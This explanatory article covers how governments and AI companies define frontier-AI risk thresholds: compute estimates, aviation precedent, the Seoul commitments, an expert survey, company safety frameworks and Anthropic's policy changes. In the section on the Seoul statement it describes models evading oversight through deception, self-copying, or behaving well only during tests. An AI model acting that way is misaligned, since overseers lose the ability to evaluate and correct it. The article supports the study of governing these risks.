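# How governments move from voluntary AI safety principles to defined risk thresholds

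## What a risk threshold is and how it differs from a principle

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a government or a company does not accept a risk. The idea is old in nuclear power and aviation but new in AI, where it mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments fear these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

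Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations that AI models should be safe. These consist mostly of safety principles, which are statements of aim, such as "AI must stay under human control", with no test of whether anyone has met them. Some governments have since set thresholds at which a developer must report, test, mitigate risks or stop, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul a group of governments promised to develop shared ones. In this debate, "threshold" can mean an amount of computation, an ability of a model or a probability of harm, and one kind of threshold cannot replace another.

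### One aim in four forms

"AI must not help people make biological weapons" is a principle. Nearly any government or developer can sign it, because it commits them to nothing that an outsider could check. Since nobody has settled how much help is too much, a literal reading would also rule out every model that can teach undergraduate microbiology.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law enforces. It specifies who will act and what they will do. For example, a company might promise to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and not to release one that has this ability until safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer. In its worked example, the "if" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance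 of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by terrorists. A developer that cannot do both holds the model back. A regulator could impose the same wording by law, which would change who can enforce the commitment but not what it measures.

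A capability threshold is a specified model ability that triggers specified duties. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that three leading developers use in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind refers to uplift (how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it) for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale. The three wordings mean nearly the same thing. Unlike the principle, they specify who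 receives the help and for what, and OpenAI's also states the baseline for comparison.

A risk threshold is stated in terms of harm rather than the model's abilities. For example, it might require that a model's release add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. These figures are invented, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a company's release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The paper points out that releasing any model means accepting some level of such risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. In 2024, it found no company with a clear limit of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks still typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

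### What a usable threshold must specify

To apply a threshold, people need to know what it measures, the value at which it takes effect, who measures it, what happens when it is crossed, and who can enforce that consequence. The four versions of the biological-weapons aim vary widely in how fully they specify these details.

| Version | What it measures | Value | Who measures | What follows | Who can enforce |
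|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nothing specific | None | Nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever the company promises to test | The company's choice | The company | Safeguards or delay, as promised | Only the company itself |
| Capability threshold | Help that a model gives to a novice | "Meaningful" help, or a test score | The developer or an outside evaluator | Set safeguards | The company, or a regulator where a law adopts the line |
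| Risk threshold | Added yearly probability of an attack | For example, one in 10,000 | Risk analysts and expert panels | More safeguards until the estimate falls below the line | The company, or a regulator where a law adopts the line |

Published capability thresholds tend to be weakest on the value that counts as crossing them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, criticizes the phrase "meaningful uplift" for identifying the right area of concern without the numbers that consistent enforcement would need. Even when a company sets a number, its measurements may be too imprecise to show whether a model has reached it. Anthropic ran trials of how much its models help people with relevant tasks, and decided in advance that a doubling of performance would be the signal to watch for. Anterola and colleagues report a result of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times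 for Claude Opus 4.5. The company then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be noise.

AI developers usually measure their own models against risk thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed the biological threshold as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's own lower threshold. Both companies were candid, but an outsider without access to the internal tests can't check either judgement. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in those four older sectors a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk, the company has to prove that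 its product meets it, and inspectors return to check. When they wrote, AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

Crossing a threshold can have milder consequences than a ban. Koessler and colleagues list several, such as a duty to notify the board or the regulator, to run deeper evaluations with outside experts, or to wait for permission. Whether any of this happens depends on enforcement. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has signalled it will probably do with the wording of its biological thresholds, but it cannot rewrite a statute.

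### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure and how they can be used. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply, and it serves as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Capability thresholds are the main trigger for additional safety measures. Risk thresholds would in theory be the best basis for deciding when such measures are necessary, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. The uses differ because computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, while harm, which is what matters to the public, is harder to estimate than computation or capabilities.

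Even capability is difficult to measure. The Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal experiment in which capable people without relevant expertise try to make a weapon, one group with the model and a control group without it. Nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the most common method in 2024. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on the real task, but good answers don't establish that it would be one. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting before test results reach the dangerous ability.

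Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to decide where capability thresholds should lie. A company or regulator would first state the acceptable risk, then model the path from a model's abilities to harm, and from this work out the ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that the limit is an added yearly probability of one in 10,000, and that experts expect two serious attempts a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If p is the chance of success with the model's help, and the model does not attract further attempts, the added risk is roughly:

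2 × (p − 0.00001)

This reaches 0.0001 when p is 0.00006, so the model hits the limit when it makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed. The capability threshold should therefore be set at the test result that indicates a sixfold uplift.

A risk threshold also has to specify its scope, including which hazards it covers together and over what period, because these choices can change its strictness as much as the number does. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three hazards together, which is about the same as the three earlier limits combined. A period of twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but could exclude the development of a biological weapon, which may take years.

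Choosing the baseline is harder. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the absolute increase that AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. If companies may also count the models they expect from rivals, each can justify its own recklessness by pointing to theirs. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021, is one way to prevent this.

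### Lines of scope and lines of acceptable risk

A scoping threshold determines who has to follow a set of rules. It does not imply that models below it are safe or that models above it pose too much risk. Similarly, drivers need a special licence for lorries above a certain weight, but this does not mean that heavier lorries are unfit for the road. Compute thresholds are scoping thresholds, and a reader who mistakes them for limits on acceptable risk will misread most of the laws that contain them.

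Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why regulators chose to base thresholds on the computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it. Developers have little reason to evade a threshold by using less computation, because doing so generally produces a less capable model. Computation also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares small firms. But it is a crude measure of risk, because some models that took enormous computation pose little risk, some much smaller ones could pose a lot, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, but should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt.

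### Estimating training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for developers who need to know whether the European Union's rules apply to them, gives the usual approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training text, counted again each time the model passes over them). The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

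C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and below 10^26, the threshold the United States adopted in 2023 and later withdrew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a Meta model of nearly the same size, with 405 billion parameters. A developer training a model with 400 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the upper one after about 42 trillion.

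The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only those active parameters. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, training on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model falls below both thresholds.

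A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, ran at half their peak speed, training the model in the example would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for about 53 days. A cloud provider could notice a job of that size without seeing the model.

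The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. The worked example stays between the two thresholds across its whole range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, but a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could be on either side of the lower threshold. There is more disagreement about which computation to count. The Commission counts fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards. It leaves out testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, so a small model can gain ability from its parent without the parent's training counting towards its total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of that run's computation, although they acknowledged that improvements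 made after the main run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Airliner design has had a numerical risk threshold for decades. US rules require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines that as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A catastrophic failure is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each type of failure separately, although people often shorten it to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Less severe failures have looser limits, about one in ten million per flight hour for "hazardous" ones and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

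The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. Because a combined analysis of every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total:

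10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Two of these three inputs were little more than round guesses, but the method worked because the regulators had an accident rate to start from. The manufacturer carries out the analysis, and the FAA decides whether the design complies, using engineering judgement as well as the calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a design that meets the figure on paper still does not comply if experience shows that the failure can occur. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft built under this approach have proved acceptably safe in service.

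Each calculation relies on test results, failure rates and years of service by identical or similar parts. For a new system without such a record, the manufacturer builds in extra caution and can relax it as operating evidence comes in.

Nothing comparable exists for AI and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues treat the risk as the product of three quantities: the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed a complete success, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can make careful estimates, but they have no record of outcomes to correct them against. In the invented calculation above, changing the estimate of an attacker's unaided chance of success greatly changes the uplift that the same limit tolerates: sixfold if the chance is one in 100,000,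 51-fold if it is one in a million, and only 1.5-fold if it is one in 10,000.

AI developers and specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records the objection that the risks of frontier models are hard to estimate because the models change constantly, have a short history of incidents and serve so many purposes. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. This reply is persuasive for ordinary malfunctions, which will leave a record as use grows. It is much less persuasive for biological attacks, because the record would consist of the attacks that the threshold is meant to prevent.

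Even in aviation, regulators do not quantify every risk. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on flight crew errors, and AI misuse depends on human intentions, which are even harder to predict. The agency also does not apply the probability rule to certain evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its likelihood. Instead, it requires particular design features and demonstrations of reliability for that equipment. Capability thresholds follow the same reasoning, because a regulator can require a test and specify the safeguards required for each result even when nobody can calculate the probability of harm.

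## The Seoul summit promise of shared thresholds

Governments began their joint work on frontier AI with principles. At the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

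The declaration contains no measure of these dangers. The countries agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and write their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". Evaluation metrics and safety tests appear only as things to work on. A country could therefore keep every promise in the text without telling a developer to test a model or delay its release.

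### The ministers' statement, clause by clause

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul, six months later. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). According to a UK government press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

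China did not sign. Its officials took part in the discussions that day, and the press release gives no reason. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Seoul, although Ireland belongs to the EU, which did. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but had not joined the earlier declaration. China's missing signature matters most because Chinese companies are the main rivals of the American developers. A government will find it harder to hold its own companies to a threshold that their competitors' government has not accepted.

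In clause 1.2 the ministers recognized that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations. They also acknowledged that governments have a role, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, in identifying thresholds at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

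Because of that condition about mitigations, a model could cross such a threshold and still be acceptable. Assessors would first ask what harm the model could do without safeguards. If it could do severe harm, the developer would need safeguards, and someone would have to judge whether they were good enough. The Seoul thresholds would therefore have worked more like capability thresholds than risk thresholds.

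The same clause lists what an assessor may consider: a model's capabilities and limitations, its propensities (what it tends to do), the robustness of its safeguards, foreseeable uses and misuses, the larger systems it may become part of, and its reach. These factors are sensible, but the ministers gave them no weights or values. Two governments could correctly apply the whole list to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

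The ministers then gave two examples of severe risk. The first, in clause 1.3, is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Like the company wordings in the previous section, "meaningfully" doesn't specify how much assistance counts. But the ministers linked the example to established international law, citing the treaties that ban both kinds of weapon and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

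Clause 1.4 concerns models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting themselves without explicit human permission. The ministers included a model's propensity to do this as well as its capability. A tendency to deceive is harder to test for than knowledge of biology, because a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. The ministers noted that they needed more data on highly autonomous systems.

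Cyberattacks are missing from both examples, although cybersecurity was one of the main worries at Bletchley.

Near the end of the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, about nine months later. Presenting a draft would have kept this promise, even if nobody adopted it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from the time, had a headline about 27 nations setting "red lines", but the article said the statement "lacked specificity".

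### The decisions left to companies

A day before the ministers signed, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The companies included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, also joined, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

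Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. It could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting where the model is used, or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

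Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the government's press release that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and that countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe". This left companies with nearly every decision that makes a threshold usable. They chose what to measure and what result would cross the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, judged whether their own safeguards were adequate, and decided whether to stop. Their home governments would contribute "as appropriate". The companies could also change their approach later if they published their reasons.

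The companies made a more definite promise than the ministers. They accepted a deadline for publishing their thresholds and a consequence for exceeding them, while the ministers only aimed to produce proposals. Both were due at the same summit, so the companies had to write their thresholds without knowing what governments would propose. Computer Weekly quoted Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as calling international agreement on such thresholds "vital".

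### The OECD survey and the summits in Paris and Delhi

In the months after Seoul, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, worked with outside researchers to ask experts what such thresholds should look like. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation asked six open questions and drew 45 participants.

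The experts' average answers on who should set thresholds were:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with governments setting outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

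The fourth option is the closest to what governments planned at Seoul, and it won no clear support. Its average was near zero, which could reflect indifference or an even split. The arrangements companies had after Seoul were closer to the first two options, which the experts liked least of all 98 statements.

The experts most supported the view that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the view that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They preferred that accredited third parties (1.28) judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They also wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonized (1.14).

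The experts agreed less about what should follow. They supported pausing development and deployment if a model has a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27). Support for a pause was weaker if a model crosses a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards (0.83). A strict rule against deploying any model above a risk threshold averaged exactly zero, mainly because the experts did not trust current estimates of risk. Numerical thresholds had only moderate support (0.62), and about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

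People from the private sector, about a fifth of the sample, were less supportive of outside scrutiny. They averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They also tended to oppose using compute thresholds to select models for closer examination (−0.17), which the others favoured (0.79). In the public consultation, 25 of the 45 participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 thought compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold.

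The survey is weak evidence of what 27 governments could agree on. More than 60% of respondents lived in the United States, the UK or France. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are. They published the results in August 2025, six months after the deadline the ministers had set themselves, and still said it was unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

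The deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held their session on thresholds. According to the OECD's account, participants noted that developers already focused on similar dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Some warned against groupthink, and against applying the same standard to each danger when the evidence differs. Cybercrime, for example, is an established problem, while the risks of autonomous AI are newer. The organizers still had open questions about how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus on setting them, and what should happen when a model crosses one. The ministers had hoped to have proposals on much the same questions by the summit.

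The main declaration of the Paris summit covered subjects such as access to AI, jobs and sustainability, and set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the UK did not. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its agenda centred on development and wider access to AI.

By January 2026, almost a year after the deadline, governments had published no authoritative shared set of thresholds. Anthropic's July 2026 policy suggests that this had not changed five months after the Delhi summit. The policy recommends, as future goals, that third parties should govern all frontier developers and that countries "should attempt to harmonize their governance, including standards of evidence".

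### What companies wrote in their frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Ten of the 12 companies were among the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) had promised to publish by February 2025 but do not appear on METR's list.

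| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 of 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
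| A schedule for evaluations | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 of 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 of 12 | None |

All 12 companies reserved the right to update their policies, but only eight stated when they would halt development. The other four had all signed the Seoul commitments. Cohere's framework differs most from the rest because it deals mainly with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination and has no conditions for halting anything.

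The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but companies set different thresholds, even for biological weapons. The start-up Magic would require strong safeguards once a non-expert could make "a viable pandemic agent" with its model's help. G42's threshold refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience". Microsoft has four levels, and a model reaches the second highest if it meaningfully helps a moderately skilled person with a known weapon, or an expert with a new one. Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so help that people can already get elsewhere may not count. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, a difference that shared thresholds would have removed.

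*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based the criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

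Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept, because the frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. Several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

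These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. To see what is already feasible, Stelling and colleagues added up the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its competitors' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. At least one AI company has already adopted each of those practices, so the objection that aviation's habits are an unfair standard for a young industry has little force here. The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. The best practices there would earn 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

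Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

### Anthropic's revision of its policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched capability thresholds with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a new model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were ready. The company introduced such safeguards in May 2025, mainly to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

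In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

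The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that Anthropic could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

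The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of the company's pledge to pause.

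Anthropic still makes a narrower pledge. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under new requirements, the company must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

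The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what competitors might do. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did so at length. It is open to dispute whether that allowance covers giving up an unconditional halt, and the commitments name nobody who could settle it. The collective problem Anthropic describes is real, but it is also a reason for governments to set the thresholds, as they planned in 2024.

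### A company meets its own threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the automation of AI research, which was not among the ministers' examples of severe risk. The company worries that if AI speeds up AI development, all the other dangers could arrive very quickly. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company will "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

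"Double" has a particular meaning here, because progress in AI multiplies. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

The company would therefore need to see or expect something like an 81-fold gain in a year.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR checked this with access to the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of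 the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. If 1.97 were even a slight underestimate, the company would already have reached a doubling.

The company's position then changed within days. Early in November, it wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which stated, in a passage Zinner quotes, that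 the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

There is a good case for counting expectations, because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and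 the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behaviour and stronger internal attacks on its safeguards. It will report on all of this, subject to outside review. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use a model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting that standard on its own.

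## Writing one threshold in full: AI help with cyberattacks

A government could probably write a measurable threshold more easily for cyberattacks than for any other danger, though the ministers in Seoul left them out of their examples of severe risk. Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, and companies and police collect data on the damage.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cases from 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A regulator could not use the phrase "severe cyber risk" alone to decide whether either model should have been on the market.

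### The companies' cyber thresholds

Several of the companies that promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds included one for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues compare the wording in frameworks published up to 2025.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | None |
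| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, beyond what other public tools offer | None |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | "Meaningful uplift" for a person of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks | None |
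| G42 | Automating attacks that could cause "critical damage" | None |
| Meta | Automated attacks on well-protected company networks, large-scale fraud, or finding serious flaws in popular software | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Magic | Effective help with real attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Costs for an expert attacker fall at least tenfold |

Anthropic said in its policy at the time that the exact threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues found that the company dropped the category in February 2026 but continued to test for cyber abilities.

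Like the companies' biological thresholds, most of these depend on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient". Suppose that novices complete 20% of a set of tasks alone and 30% with a model's help. One evaluator could report that the model raises performance by half and another that it adds ten percentage points, but neither could use the policy to show whether the gain is "meaningful". OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, proposed a clearer test, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later removed the figure for unknown reasons.

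Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the threshold counts as safe however uncertain the measurement. Many frameworks do not clearly state the baseline for comparison. Some also do not specify whether the threshold applies to a model used by a novice or an expert, so a company could underestimate the risk by testing only with novices. Finally, the companies concentrate on spectacular attacks and may overlook a gradual increase in ordinary crime.

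The companies' thresholds also differ in kind. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model adds. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers have access to it.

### How a Bayesian network works

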